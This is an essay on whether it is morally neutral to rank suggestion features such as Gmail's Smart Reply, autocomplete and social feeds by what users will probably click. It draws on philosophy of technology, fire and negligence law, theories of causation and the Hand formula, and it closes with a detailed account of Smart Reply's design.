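# Is it morally neutral to optimise suggestion features for what users will probably choose?

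## What suggestion features predict and what calling that neutral could mean

A suggestion feature offers ready-made options that the user can take or ignore. Gmail offers short replies under an email, Google Search offers endings for a half-typed query, code editors offer the next few lines of a program, and some chatbots offer questions to ask next. A social media feed is similar because it offers a handful of posts out of a vast number.

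Companies often design suggestion features to show each person whatever that person is most likely to pick. This seems neutral because the company takes no position on what anyone should write, search for or read, and the user can ignore every option. Critics answer that someone chose to make clicks the target, and that this choice has consequences, some of them for people who never used the product. Much of the argument depends on what "neutral" means. It can stand for at least three claims, and each would take different evidence to refute: that the tool has no values of its own, that the designer only reflects what users want, or that the effects are too small to matter.

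### From candidates to clicks and back

A product cannot evaluate every option, so it first uses a method that takes little compute to narrow the pool to a set of candidates. A model then estimates the probability that the user will pick each candidate if it is shown, and this estimate is the predicted choice. The product displays the top few candidates and logs what the user does with them, and engineers train the next model on the logs.

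Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, explain that after scoring posts, large platforms make a further pass to enforce secondary aims, such as variety from one post to the next. They also stress that platforms add clicks, pauses and shares to their training logs, so a platform with more users makes better predictions, which attract more users. But the logs cover only the options that the product displayed, so an option that the model underrates is rarely displayed and produces little data to correct the error.

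A ranker can predict several reactions at once. Companies speak of engagement, meaning measured reactions such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent, and they combine the predictions into one score:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight. X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed in a public repository belonging to the AI company xAI, and xAI's documentation describes a score of this form. The feed draws posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform, and a model built on xAI's Grok predicts how likely the user is to react to each post. PPC Land, a trade publication, reported that in the January 2026 release X had replaced all its hand-written ranking features with what the model learns from users' past reactions.

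People also set the target when they choose how to compare versions of a product. Before a company adopts a new version, it usually runs an A/B test, which randomly gives users different versions, and it needs some number to pick the winner. The University of Toronto's *Recommender System Objectives* (2023), a teaching module on the ethics of these systems, gives an example from Gmail, the percentage of active users who visited on five or more days in the past week. Keeping whichever versions raise that number gradually steers the product towards it, even if no algorithm optimises it directly.

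Since 2025 some companies have merged the steps of retrieving candidates and ranking them. *OneRec* (Deng and Wang, 2025) presents a single model at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that generates a list of videos directly. Each request from a user normally gives one chance to display results, so engineers don't learn how the same person would have reacted to a different list. Deng and Wang therefore trained a second model, called a reward model, to score lists in place of the user, and used those scores to steer the first model's training.

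*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) reports a resulting gain of 1.68% in total watch time and describes a system called OneSug that applies the approach to suggested search queries. *GR-LLMs* (2025) reports that OneSug learns from live users' feedback, and *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports that the second version of OneRec also takes its rewards directly from real reactions. Most deployments still use the older design, in which the generative model only supplies candidates for a separate ranker, according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026). Both designs optimise for the user's reaction, but the newer one does so earlier, when the model generates the options. That will matter most where the option is free text rather than a video from a catalogue.

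### The claim that the tool has no values

A knife can kill someone or peel an orange for a starving person, and many people conclude that only the use deserves praise or blame. Philosophers call this the value-neutrality thesis, though few defend it in print. The fullest defence is a 2014 essay by the philosopher Joseph Pitt. *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (Miller, 2021) reconstructs Pitt's argument from two premises. The first is that if artefacts held values in any interesting sense, we could identify those values by examining the artefacts. The second is that we cannot do this. The conclusion is that artefacts either hold no values or hold them only trivially.

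Pitt supports the second premise with the blueprint of a highway overpass. The drawing has numbers for the clearance and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing on it marks one as a human value and the other as plain engineering. Pitt sees bricks and pavement in the finished road and asks, "where are the values?" It is also unclear whose values they would be, since a university football stadium may mean prestige to the president, a career to the players and something else to the students.

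The overpass was a pointed choice, because Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, had made such bridges famous. Robert Moses, who ran much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, put about two hundred low overpasses across the Long Island parkways. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses. Winner, relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, says they were meant to keep poor and Black New Yorkers off the parkways, and that this limited their access to the public park at Jones Beach. Historians have since disputed the evidence about Moses's motives. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, argues that the philosophical point holds despite this dispute, because Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* embody values, and the mere possibility of such a bridge would refute that claim.

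Winner's other main example fits suggestion features better, because nobody set out to cause the harm. The mechanical tomato harvester cut costs in California by five to seven dollars a ton, but only large farms could afford its price of more than $50,000. The number of tomato growers fell from about four thousand in the early 1960s to about six hundred in 1973, and by the late 1970s some thirty-two thousand jobs had gone. Breeders developed harder, less tasty tomatoes that could withstand the machine. Winner knew of nobody who thought the engineers had plotted this. They had worked for a long time inside a research system that favoured big growers, and they built a machine that suited those growers.

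Later philosophers have tried to say exactly when an artefact embodies a value. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes contrast a knife, whose function of cutting is separate from any good it may serve, with a sea dike, whose function of protecting against flooding is hardly separable from the value of safety. Miller proposes a test: an artefact embodies a value if some function of it is value-laden, certain physical features are necessary to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. Heyndels argues that Pitt wrongly treats artefacts as lumps of matter. Artefacts have functions, and historians and sociologists routinely identify these empirically, including harmful ones that nobody intended. Miller and Heyndels both discuss the example of an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but failed to follow a Black man's.

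A feature that ranks by predicted clicks does rather well under some of these tests. Its function is to offer options that people will choose. Like cutting, that function can serve good or bad ends, so by van de Poel and Kroes's contrast the feature looks more like the knife than the dike. It does not obviously fail Miller's test either, since the ranking can also be justified as saving people from searching through things they do not want. A critic has a more promising argument in Heyndels's unintended functions. If a click-ranker regularly contributes to some wider harm, the harm counts against it whatever its makers intended, but the critic then has to produce evidence about the particular product.

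Pitt's demand to be shown the value is, however, easier to meet in software than in a concrete structure. In the scoring formula above, one can point to the weights, which somebody chose to set how much a reply counts relative to a like. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, argue that specifying any objective involves value judgements, because it settles which goals count, how much they count, and which are left out. Optimisation, they write, "is not ethically neutral simply because it is quantitative and scientific". They do not hold that such choices are always harmful. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) makes the related argument that bias can lie in an algorithm itself and not only in the data.

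Learned models make values even harder to point to. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann observes that earlier releases of X's code openly showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts, while the current one, in which a Grok-based model controls the selection, is less transparent than it first appears. Heyndels uses nearly the same case and argues that a value need only be identifiable by someone with the right skills. That seems correct, but skill in reading code is no longer enough, and an auditor has to test what the system shows people.

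The outcome of this debate may not matter much. Pitt accepts that people build things with ends in mind and denies only that the things themselves contain those ends. If Pitt is right, responsibility stays with people, including those who chose the ranking target. Developers can use the neutrality thesis to evade responsibility, as Heyndels notes, but the thesis does not justify doing so.

### The claim that the designer only reflects what users want

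A designer might concede that the optimisation target is a choice but defend it as the most modest one available, since users decide and the ranker follows their decisions. That defence depends on what it means for users to want something. Lazar and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, the choices people make among the options they notice, from considered preferences, the choices they would make with adequate information, a wider range of options and enough self-control. In their example, many users complain about the angry tone of online debate but still engage with posts that provoke them, perhaps because they underestimate the cumulative harm, have nothing better on offer or act on impulse.

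A click is therefore a measurable proxy for what the designer wants. The Toronto module illustrates the difference between the two with a standard model of search behaviour, in which a user clicks only after looking at an item and finding it attractive, and any satisfaction comes later. The service records the click but has to infer whether the user was satisfied.

An invented example shows when the gap matters. Users click suggestion A 12% of the time it appears, and half of those who click are later glad they did. They click suggestion B 8% of the time, and 90% of those are glad. The click-through rate (CTR), which is clicks on a suggestion divided by the number of times it appeared, puts A first. Per thousand appearances the full picture is this:

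| Suggestion | Clicks | Clicks people are glad of | Clicks people are not glad of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 72 | 8 |

B produces more welcome clicks than A (7.2% of appearances against 6%) and far fewer unwelcome ones. A company that swapped A for B and looked only at CTR would see it fall by a third and would probably reverse the change. It would have to ask people afterwards to see the improvement. Some platforms include survey answers in their scores, according to Lazar and colleagues, but behaviour remains the dominant signal.

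The arithmetic also limits the criticism. Let c be a suggestion's CTR and g the share of clickers who are later glad, so that welcome clicks are c × g. B then gets more welcome clicks than A only if g_B / g_A is greater than c_A / c_B. In the example, these ratios are 1.8 and 1.5. If 65% of A's clickers were glad, A would get more welcome clicks as well as more clicks. If g were the same for every option, even at 50%, ranking by CTR would give the same order as ranking by welcome clicks. A critic therefore has to show that regret falls more heavily on the options that attract the most clicks, not just that people regret many of their clicks. Bait produces this pattern by design, while suggested code completions may hardly produce it at all.

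The claim can also fail because the suggestion alters the choice it supposedly reflects. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek makes a similar argument about guns, which he considers more than instruments because holding one turns a person into a potential gunman. Miller, who carried an M-16 for about three years of military service in a non-combat role, remembers it as a heavy broomstick. Miller also quotes Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx and felt like a superhero when he carried a gun as a teenager. Introspection cannot settle which experience is typical, but the effect of suggestions can be tested by comparing what people choose when they see an option with what they choose when they do not.

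People also want things they can't express with a click. For example, a person may value a public sphere that supports democratic deliberation, but, as Lazar and colleagues observe, no single action on a feed would express this.

Defenders of click-based ranking can reasonably ask what should replace it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a serious question, because a ranking system needs an objective and a list of harms to avoid does not supply one. Lazar and colleagues, who criticise engagement ranking, concede that a purely chronological feed becomes unmanageable as a user's network grows and lets newer posts crowd out more relevant ones. Overriding people's choices for their own good raises a different difficulty. Stray and colleagues describe a user who asks for dieting videos and whom the platform could identify as having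 an eating disorder. They ask whether the platform may, or even must, override the request if research shows that the videos harm such people.

The best defence of calling these features neutral is probably that clicks are often the most practical evidence of what people want. That can be a sound reason for using them, but it is a judgement about evidence that may be wrong for a given product, and it is a weaker claim than saying that the designer merely reflects what users want.

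### The claim that the effects are too small to matter

Someone can accept this claim and reject the other two. A ranking rule may reflect values and be wrong about what people want, yet the worst result may be a few wasted seconds. In the invented example, showing A instead of B produces 52 extra unwelcome clicks per thousand appearances. Few people would call that a moral problem if each click opens a dull article, but more would if some of the clicks open a dieting video for a person with an eating disorder.

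Refuting the claim would take evidence about the stakes: how bad the possible harm is, how likely it is, how many people it reaches and how easily someone can undo it. For the largest systems, this evidence is less clear than public argument suggests. Rigorous studies of whether recommenders cause the ills of online debate have given mixed results, as Lazar and colleagues acknowledge. Stray and colleagues say the same of research on social media recommendation and adolescent well-being, polarisation and news consumption. These results are a reason to doubt both that recommenders cause such harms and that they have no effect.

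An effect that is small in one case may not be small when it is scaled up or repeated. If a feature appears a billion times a day and seriously misleads someone once in every hundred thousand appearances, it does so ten thousand times a day. Laufer and colleagues add that a decision can be optimal once and harmful as a habit. Their example is predictive policing software, which directed police to neighbourhoods where they had recorded crime before, and so could set off a runaway feedback loop. A suggestion feature that retrains on clicks on its own suggestions has the same structure, usually with much milder consequences.

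### Questions for a particular case

Each of the three claims is true of some suggestion features and false of others, so each product has to be judged separately. That judgement depends mostly on five questions.

- Does the choice match considered preference? Later regret is evidence, as are survey answers that diverge from clicks. The point to check is whether regret clusters on the options that the ranking favours.
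- Does the suggestion change what people choose? Answering this takes a comparison with people who saw no suggestion, or a different one. A high acceptance rate, the share of text or code suggestions that users keep, cannot answer it alone.
- Whom else does it affect? Stray and colleagues count content producers and non-users among the stakeholders. An email reply has a recipient, and a suggested search query may contain a stranger's name.
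- What are the stakes? Severity, likelihood, reach and reversibility can point in different directions, and a harm that is trivial for nearly everyone may be grave for a few.
- What could the designer foresee and cheaply prevent? The law has long put a similar question to people who light fires. Laufer and colleagues accept that some consequences are too remote or too odd to blame on carelessness, but argue that documented failures can inform the standard of care for whoever builds next. They also warn that the objective alone will not reveal whether its designer overlooked a value or left it out on purpose. For that one needs to know what the people involved had been told, and when.

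## Responsibility for fire and how far the comparison carries

Someone who lights a bonfire has to watch it even if they mean no harm, because they know that fire can spread to a neighbour's land. A similar argument can be made about suggestion features. A company that optimises for what users will probably choose can foresee that some options will attract clicks because they mislead, and that the next model will learn from those clicks. The company therefore owes similar care to the people affected, whatever it intended.

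This argument avoids much of the dispute about neutrality. A flame has no values, and the person who lit it may have had excellent reasons, but they are still responsible for watching it. The argument needs an account of how much care people who light fires owe, and courts have given very different answers over six centuries. It also has to answer the objection that fire spreads by itself, whereas a suggestion does nothing until a user decides to take it.

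### From "his fire" to unusual uses of land

English law once held a person liable for the damage when his fire escaped, under a custom lawyers called *ignis suus*, Latin for "his fire". Elleray (2016) explains in *Fire Damage to Property and the Non-negligent Defendant* that the old form of claim accused the defendant of keeping his fire negligently, but "negligently" meant only that he had failed to contain it. Lawyers now call this strict liability, which means the victim does not have to prove carelessness.

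The leading early case is *Beaulieu v Finglam* (1401). According to the passage of the judgment in Wikiwand's *Beaulieu v Finglam*, a householder was liable for a fire that a servant or guest started by accident, but not for one that an outsider started against the householder's will. A judge in *Mason v Levy Autoparts of England Ltd* (1967) put the old rule more generally. Under this rule, the strictest version of the law, the person whose land the fire escaped from was liable unless he could prove that a stranger or an act of God had started or spread it.

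The law was severe because fire was a serious danger in towns where people lived close together and, as Estates Gazette's *Legal notes* points out, before insurance the loss had to fall on someone. Parliament softened the rule in 1774 for fires that began by accident, but people still had to deal sensibly with a fire once it had started. In *Musgrove v Pandelis* (1919) a chauffeur started a car in a garage below some rented rooms, and flames appeared at the carburettor. If he had turned off the petrol tap at once, the fuel in the carburettor would have burned itself out. He wasted time, the fire spread, and the courts held his employer liable.

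A broader rule came from a case about water. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, recounts how John Rylands's new reservoir burst through an abandoned mine shaft and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mines. Rylands was not at fault, but he had to pay. Justice Blackburn reasoned that a person who collects on his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it at his peril" (quoted in UBC Wiki). When the case reached the House of Lords in 1868 as *Rylands v Fletcher*, Lord Cairns distinguished this from the "natural" use of land, for which an owner would not be liable in the same way. Frederick Pollock, a leading legal writer of the time, called the result a "duty of insuring safety". Steele and Merkin explain in *Insurance between neighbours* that Pollock meant someone who exposes a neighbour to an extraordinary risk in effect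 becomes the neighbour's insurer, even though creating the risk was not wrongful.

Later judges narrowed the rule. In Rickards v Lothian (1913), an intruder caused a fourth-floor bathroom to overflow, which ruined a dealer's books two floors below. The building's manager was not liable because the rule covers only "some special use bringing with it increased danger to others" (quoted by Brennan), and plumbing is not a special use. In Stannard v Gore (2012), a fire at a Hereford tyre fitter's spread to the business next door. The trial judge held the tyre fitter strictly liable, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. HSF Kramer's *No strict liability for accidental fire damage* (2012) explains that tyres are not exceptionally dangerous in themselves, so the neighbour had to prove negligence. UK Human Rights Blog's *Why is the Law of Fire like a student fridge?* (2012) observes that judges had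 by then added the words "exceptionally", "extraordinary" and "unusual" to Blackburn's formula. The High Court of Australia had already abolished the rule.

### Common usage in American law

American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, lists six factors for identifying them. Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, reproduces five: how high the risk is, how great the harm is likely to be, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, how far the activity is "a matter of common usage", and whether it suits the place. The study guide Fiveable includes the sixth, which is whether the dangers outweigh the activity's value to the community.

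The Restatement (Third), from 2010, requires that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage. As Shavell explains, blasting meets both conditions, while driving fails the second because a large fraction of the community drives. Even a single company's activity can count as common if it is present throughout the community, as a gas network is.

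Most suggestion features would meet neither condition. Hardly any create a highly significant risk of physical harm, and predictive text is about as common as driving. On this test, the fire analogy cannot justify making a company pay for every harm that follows from a suggestion, no matter how careful the company was. The company would still have a duty to take reasonable care.

Shavell thinks the common-usage condition is a mistake. If only one person in a town does something dangerous, the law may hold them strictly liable. If hundreds of their neighbours take up the same activity, each is as dangerous as the first and the total harm is far greater, but none of them is strictly liable any longer. Shavell traces the condition to the advisers who drafted the first Restatement in 1938 and finds no other country that uses it. If he is right, the fact that everyone has autocomplete is a poor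 reason to expect less care. But he would keep the requirement of serious danger, and that alone would exempt most suggestion features from strict liability.

Shavell also identifies two gaps in a rule based on negligence. Courts can enforce only the precautions they can assess from outside, so a builder may keep an old crane if nobody could prove that it needed replacing. And a builder who takes proper care has no legal reason to use cranes less. Similarly, outsiders rarely know which other ranking targets a company's engineers tried, and a duty to rank carefully doesn't determine how often the product should interrupt people with suggestions. A designer who wants to act well, and not just avoid losing a lawsuit, has to consider both the alternative targets and the frequency of suggestions.

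### The breeze, the petrol and the click

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré used the example of a fire to explain when someone else's later act relieves a person of responsibility. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), they imagine a man who drops a lit cigarette in bracken. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down, the man caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to die out and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it. The forest would have survived without the cigarette in both cases, so the difference must lie in what happened afterwards.

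Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds two principles behind such judgements. People treat as a cause whatever departs from the normal course of events, and a breeze does not. They also give special weight to human choice. For Hart and Honoré, a "free deliberate and informed" act breaks the causal connection, even if the act was probable, when the person intends to exploit the situation that the earlier event created.

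A click is usually deliberate and, in the ordinary sense, free, though plaintiffs in the lawsuits over addictive design dispute how free it is on some products. Users much less often know about the harm, and they hardly ever intend it. Someone who picks a suggested search query and ends up on a fraudulent site was looking for their bank. That click is more like the breeze, because it is a normal event that the designer was counting on. A user who picks a suggested insult to hurt a colleague is more like the stranger with the petrol.

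A real case depended on the same contrast. In Open Casebook's *Watson v. Ky. & Ind. Bridge & Ry Co*, gasoline from a derailed tank car ran into a street, and Charles Duerr threw a match into it. Duerr said he had lit a cigar and had not noticed the gasoline, but other evidence suggested he meant to ignite it. On Hart and Honoré's principles, whoever negligently derailed the car caused the explosion if Duerr's story was true, but not if he meant to ignite the gasoline. Most users whose clicks lead to harm are like Duerr in his own account, in that they do not intend it.

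In *Causality and Rights*, Thomson (1987) illustrates Hart and Honoré's view with an example even closer to a predicted click. You secretly arrange the wiring in two houses so that when I next sneeze, a fire starts in Jones's house. Your wiring, not my sneeze, caused the fire. Like the wirer, the designer of a suggestion feature relies on an innocent person to complete the process. But the wirer wants the fire, whereas the designer wants the click and would usually prefer that no harm followed. The example therefore supports holding designers answerable for harms they knew would follow, but is less useful for judging harms they merely failed to think of.

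Thomson doubts that Hart and Honoré have described causes. She reads them as describing when people *say* that one thing caused another, which is often when they want someone to blame. In her main example, a badly aimed brick bounces off a passer-by and destroys another man's eye. She argues that the passer-by's walking there helped cause the injury, though the passer-by did nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, the design and the click can both be causes of a harm, and calling one the cause does not settle who should be held responsible for it.

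The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* reports two objections to the idea that a later act breaks the chain of causation: the criteria are too vague to decide hard cases, and criteria that suit explaining events may not suit assigning blame. Summers concedes that Hart and Honoré relied on their own intuitions about language, but cites later psychological experiments that broadly support both principles. Those experiments are evidence of how people assign causes, not of whether they do so fairly. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, argues that whether a later act breaks the chain depends partly on moral argument, and that criminal and civil law may legitimately differ about it. If so, the fact that the user chose a suggestion cannot by itself show that the designer is not responsible, because whether the user's choice has that effect is part of the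 dispute.

We can also hold designers responsible without deciding whether a click is more like a breeze or petrol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who advise, encourage or deceive others, or who provide the opportunity for a harmful act, are often legally responsible even where it would be odd to say that they caused it. A suggestion feature can fairly be described as providing an opportunity.

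### When someone else's act was very likely

The best-known English decision on expected wrongdoing by others is the House of Lords' *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970). In 1962 three officers took a group of trainees from a Borstal, an institution for young offenders, to an island in Poole Harbour. The officers had orders to keep the trainees under control but went to bed. Seven trainees escaped, took a yacht and rammed another. Five of the group had escaped from Borstals before, and there were boats all around the island. The judges assumed that these allegations were true and decided, by a majority, that the Home Office could be liable to the owners of the damaged yacht.

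The Home Office argued that nobody is responsible for the wrongs of an adult who is not acting on their behalf. Lord Reid replied that the claim was about the officers' own carelessness, and that they knew what it would probably lead to. He held that the chain of causation survives a later human act only if that act was "something very likely to happen", not just a foreseeable possibility. If it was that likely, it does not matter whether it was innocent or criminal.

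Lord Reid relied partly on a Scottish case from 1889 that resembles engagement ranking quite closely. A promoter advertised that a balloon would come down near a recreation ground and charged spectators for admission. The balloon landed in a neighbouring field, and the crowd rushed in, broke the fences and destroyed the crops. The promoter said he had not wanted these people there and was not responsible for what outsiders did. The court let the farmers' claim proceed. Lord Shand accepted that merely gathering a crowd does not normally make someone responsible for it, but said the promoter would be liable if the crowd and its behaviour were the natural and probable result of the advertisement.

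Under both Hart and Honoré's theory and Lord Reid's test, a user's innocent click does not excuse the designer. If a user deliberately does harm in a way that the designer had predicted, that choice breaks the causal chain under Hart and Honoré's theory, even though it was probable, but not under Lord Reid's test. Jane Stapleton, one of Hart and Honoré's main critics, cites *Dorset Yacht* against them, as Summers notes.

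Weinrib also criticised Lord Reid's test in an early comment, *Causation, Care and Criminals*, calling the replacement of foreseeability by likelihood startling and noting that Lord Reid drew on only two of the many cases about intervening acts. The choice between foreseeability and likelihood can decide who pays. In the Court of Appeal case *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981), squatters had done nearly £30,000 of damage and theft in Mrs Lamb's house, and she wanted the local council to pay. The official who first heard the claim applied Lord Reid's test and found the loss too remote.

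In the previous section's invented example, users clicked suggestion A 12% of the time, so a click was improbable on any one occasion. Similarly, Lord Reid observed that a person who buys a lottery ticket may foresee winning, but nobody would call winning the probable result. The company that ranks suggestions is in the position of the lottery's organiser, who can be practically certain that somebody will win. Over a thousand appearances, A will almost certainly get about 120 clicks. It seems right to judge the company by what it could expect across all those appearances, since it chose the ranking rule for all of them at once.

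But a click can be likely without harm being likely. The damage began when the trainees took a boat, whereas most clicks hurt nobody. A model that predicts clicks very accurately may give its makers no information about the one click in a million that ends badly. Their duty to guard against that outcome depends on how bad it would be and how difficult or expensive it would be to prevent.

### The Hand formula at two scales

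Judge Learned Hand expressed those considerations as algebra in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). The *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944 after a tug's crew had adjusted its lines. It struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have saved it, but the bargee, the man in charge of the barge, had been away for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Hand had to decide whether the bargee's absence was a failure of care that should reduce what the barge's owner could recover.

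Hand wrote P for the probability that a barge breaks away, L for the injury that would result, and B for the burden of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

The values change with place and time. A storm or a crowded harbour raises the risk, but a bargee must be able to go ashore sometimes. The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee on board during daylight working hours at a busy wartime pier, unless he had some excuse for being away.

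Suppose a suggested search query leads a few people to dangerous advice about a medicine, one appearance in ten million ends in an injury, and an injury costs $5,000 on average. The expected harm per appearance is then $0.0005. For $20,000 a year, the company could have a pharmacist monitor and correct the suggestion, which would prevent 60% of the injuries. The fair comparison is between the $20,000 and the harm the pharmacist would prevent, since the other 40% of injuries would happen anyway.

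| Appearances per day | Expected injuries per year | Expected harm per year | Harm prevented per year | Cost of the pharmacist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.365 | $1,825 | $1,095 | $20,000 |
| 100 million | 3,650 | $18.25 million | $10.95 million | $20,000 |

A service owes this precaution once the suggestion appears about 183,000 times a day, so the large service plainly owes it and the small one does not. Scale also affects what each company can know. The small service would expect one injury in nearly three years and might never connect it with the suggestion, while the large one would expect ten a day and could find the pattern if it looked.

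Scale makes this difference only because the pharmacist costs the same however often the suggestion appears. An automatic check that prevented the same share of injuries would save $0.0003 per appearance. If it cost $0.0001 each time, both companies would be obliged to run it, and if it cost $0.001, neither would. Scale also doesn't affect whether they should withdraw the suggestion. If it saves users time worth $0.001 per appearance, removing it would cost more than the $0.0005 of harm it prevents, however many people see it. A large audience is therefore a strong reason to pay for review and testing, but is not in itself a reason to remove a feature.

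That last calculation is somewhat uncomfortable because it weighs small conveniences for millions of people against injuries to a few others. Hand's algebra has no term for who gains and who loses. Hand offered it tentatively, to bring out the idea, and it is probably best used that way here. The example also involves real injuries. Adding up trivial harms is harder to justify, as the controversy over Facebook's emotion experiment showed.

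### Where suggestions differ from fire

The neighbour whose crops burn got nothing from the bonfire and never agreed to it. A person who takes a suggestion usually wants it, and may be better off even if it is imperfect, so the analogy is weak when the person who clicks also bears the harm. Even then, someone who clicks on bait has agreed only to open a page, not to whatever the page left out. The analogy is strongest for people who, much like the neighbour, had no choice, such as the recipient of a careless suggested reply or a stranger whose name appears in a suggested query.

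Fire also does a kind of damage that everyone recognises. Lord Reid distinguished this from economic loss, since traders may lawfully hurt their rivals through competition. A publisher that loses readers because a feed ranks someone else's headlines higher has suffered economic loss of this kind. Everyone knows that fire spreads, but the evidence about recommenders is mixed, so it is harder to say what their designers should have foreseen.

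Some influences also fade. Simester imagines dropping a ping-pong ball into a turbulent stream that later divides in two. The person who drops the ball decides where it starts but doesn't control which branch it takes, because so many other forces act on it before the fork. One suggestion's effect on the tone of public debate may fade in the same way, but the effect of a wrong dose in a suggested answer does not, because little happens between reading the dose and taking it.

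The designer's duty is heavier because a company can see what users do with a suggestion and can usually remove it within hours, whereas a fire's owner can no longer control it once it has crossed the hedge. The company is like the chauffeur who could have turned off the petrol tap. When removal is that easy, a company that has learned of a serious problem has little excuse for leaving the suggestion up.

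Most suggestion features, however, are better compared to a kitchen hearth. A hearth fire can burn down a street, but people who cook on one need only take ordinary care. The law was once stricter, and the hearth was the standard example of a fire that one kept at one's own risk. In *Turberville v Stamp*, a case from the 1690s, a man's burning stubble destroyed a neighbour's clothes. The man's lawyer argued that the custom of strict liability covered only fires in houses, which a man kept "at his own peril". The argument failed, but only because the court applied the custom to the field as well.

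That history does not undermine the comparison, because the care judges required depended on the hazard. They were strict about household fires when houses stood close together and nobody had insurance, and as conditions changed they came to reserve strictness for unusual dangers. For a feature that offers "Thanks!" under an email, ordinary care may mean only testing it before release, reading complaints and fixing the problems they reveal. A feature that suggests medical questions to a hundred million people a day calls for specialist review and continuous monitoring, even if both features rank their options by the same rule.

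## Gmail's suggested replies

Someone who taps a suggested "Thanks!" in Gmail saves a few seconds, and another person receives the message. That makes suggested replies a good test of the defence that users can ignore what they don't like, because the recipient never sees the options and can't turn them down. Google's engineers have also described the system in enough detail to show where they followed predictions of what users would choose and where they overrode them.

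Google launched the feature as Smart Reply in November 2015, in its email app Inbox by Gmail. Under some messages the app displayed three short replies, and the user could tap one, edit it and send it. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) reported in *Smart Reply* that the feature was soon helping to write 10% of all replies sent from Inbox on phones.

### How Smart Reply picked three replies

The first step was a trigger model, a neural network that estimated whether the user was likely to answer a message from a phone. Only about 11% of messages scored high enough to get suggestions. This served the click objective by keeping suggestions off newsletters and other mail that nobody answers, and it saved computing power. Kannan and colleagues also wanted to withhold suggestions where a short reply would be inappropriate, such as on sensitive topics. That requires a separate judgement, but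 the network learned from records of which messages people had answered. Those records are a poor guide to what is sensitive, because people do answer sad news from their phones.

For the messages that remained, a second network looked for the most likely reply:

r* = the reply r in R with the highest P(r | o)

Here o is the original message, R is the set of permitted replies, and P(r | o) is the probability that someone who received o would write r. The network was an LSTM, which processes text one word at a time. It scored "Sounds good" by multiplying the probability that a reply to the message begins with "Sounds" by the probability that "good" comes next. Google trained it on real emails and their replies, adjusting it to maximise the probability it gave to those replies.

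The replies people type differ slightly from the ones they would tap. The system began optimising for taps at a later stage, when it selected which three replies to show together. Kannan and colleagues wanted a set that would "maximize the likelihood that one is chosen".

The engineers limited the network to an approved set of replies because a likely reply could still be a bad one. "Thanks hon!" was too familiar for many situations and "Leave me alone" was offensive. They also disliked "yup, got it thx", which was too informal to match the rest of the app. To build the set, they started from a few million of the most common sentences in users' emails and sorted them by intent, such as thanking or declining. An algorithm did most of the sorting from a few labelled examples, and human raters checked the results.

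This is the clearest case in the design of a quality standard that did not come from clicks, but the standard was vague. Raters judged whether a reply belonged with others of the same intent, and that alone would not remove a rude one. Privacy rules also prevented the engineers from reading individual emails, so they could judge a sentence but not how it would sound between two particular people.

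The last step was a diversity rule. The three highest-scoring replies often meant the same thing, so the system showed only one reply for each intent. It also usually offered the user a way to say no. If the top two replies included a clear yes and none of the top three was a refusal, the system replaced the third with the most likely refusal. Kannan and colleagues illustrate the result with the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?"

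| Position | Likeliest replies | After a penalty for generic replies | Shown to the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Yes, I'll be there. | Sure, I'll be there. | Sure, I'll be there. |
| Second | Yes, I will be there. | Yes, I can. | Yes, I can. |
| Third | I'll be there. | Yes, I can be there. | Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow. |

Varied suggestions help get more clicks. Suppose 70% of people would tap some form of yes and 15% some form of no. Three versions of yes could get taps from at most 70% of people, while a set with both yes and no could reach 85%. When Google switched off the whole diversity step, the click-through rate fell by about 7.5% in relative terms, which would take a rate of 10% down to 9.25%.

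The engineers gave a different reason for the forced refusal. They had noticed that the network strongly favoured positive replies, and they thought a negative option was important "in order to give the user a real choice". They would apparently have wanted it even if it lost some clicks. It is unclear whether it did, because the 7.5% figure covers the entire diversity step.

### Where the likeliest reply was a bad one

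An early prototype suggested "I love you" in response to almost anything. Google's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) explains that the network was doing what its engineers had trained it to do. People often write "I love you" in emails, so it was a safe guess when the network had no strong prediction.

The engineers fixed this by comparing each reply's probability with how common it was in general. Suppose a colleague proposes lunch, and the network gives "I love you" a probability of 2% and "Tuesday works for me" 1%. If "I love you" makes up 2% of all replies and "Tuesday works for me" only 0.01%, then the first is no more likely than usual, while the second is a hundred times more likely and should rank first. Google applied only a light version of this penalty on common replies, which also pushed the generic "Yes!" out of the top ten replies to the meeting invitation.

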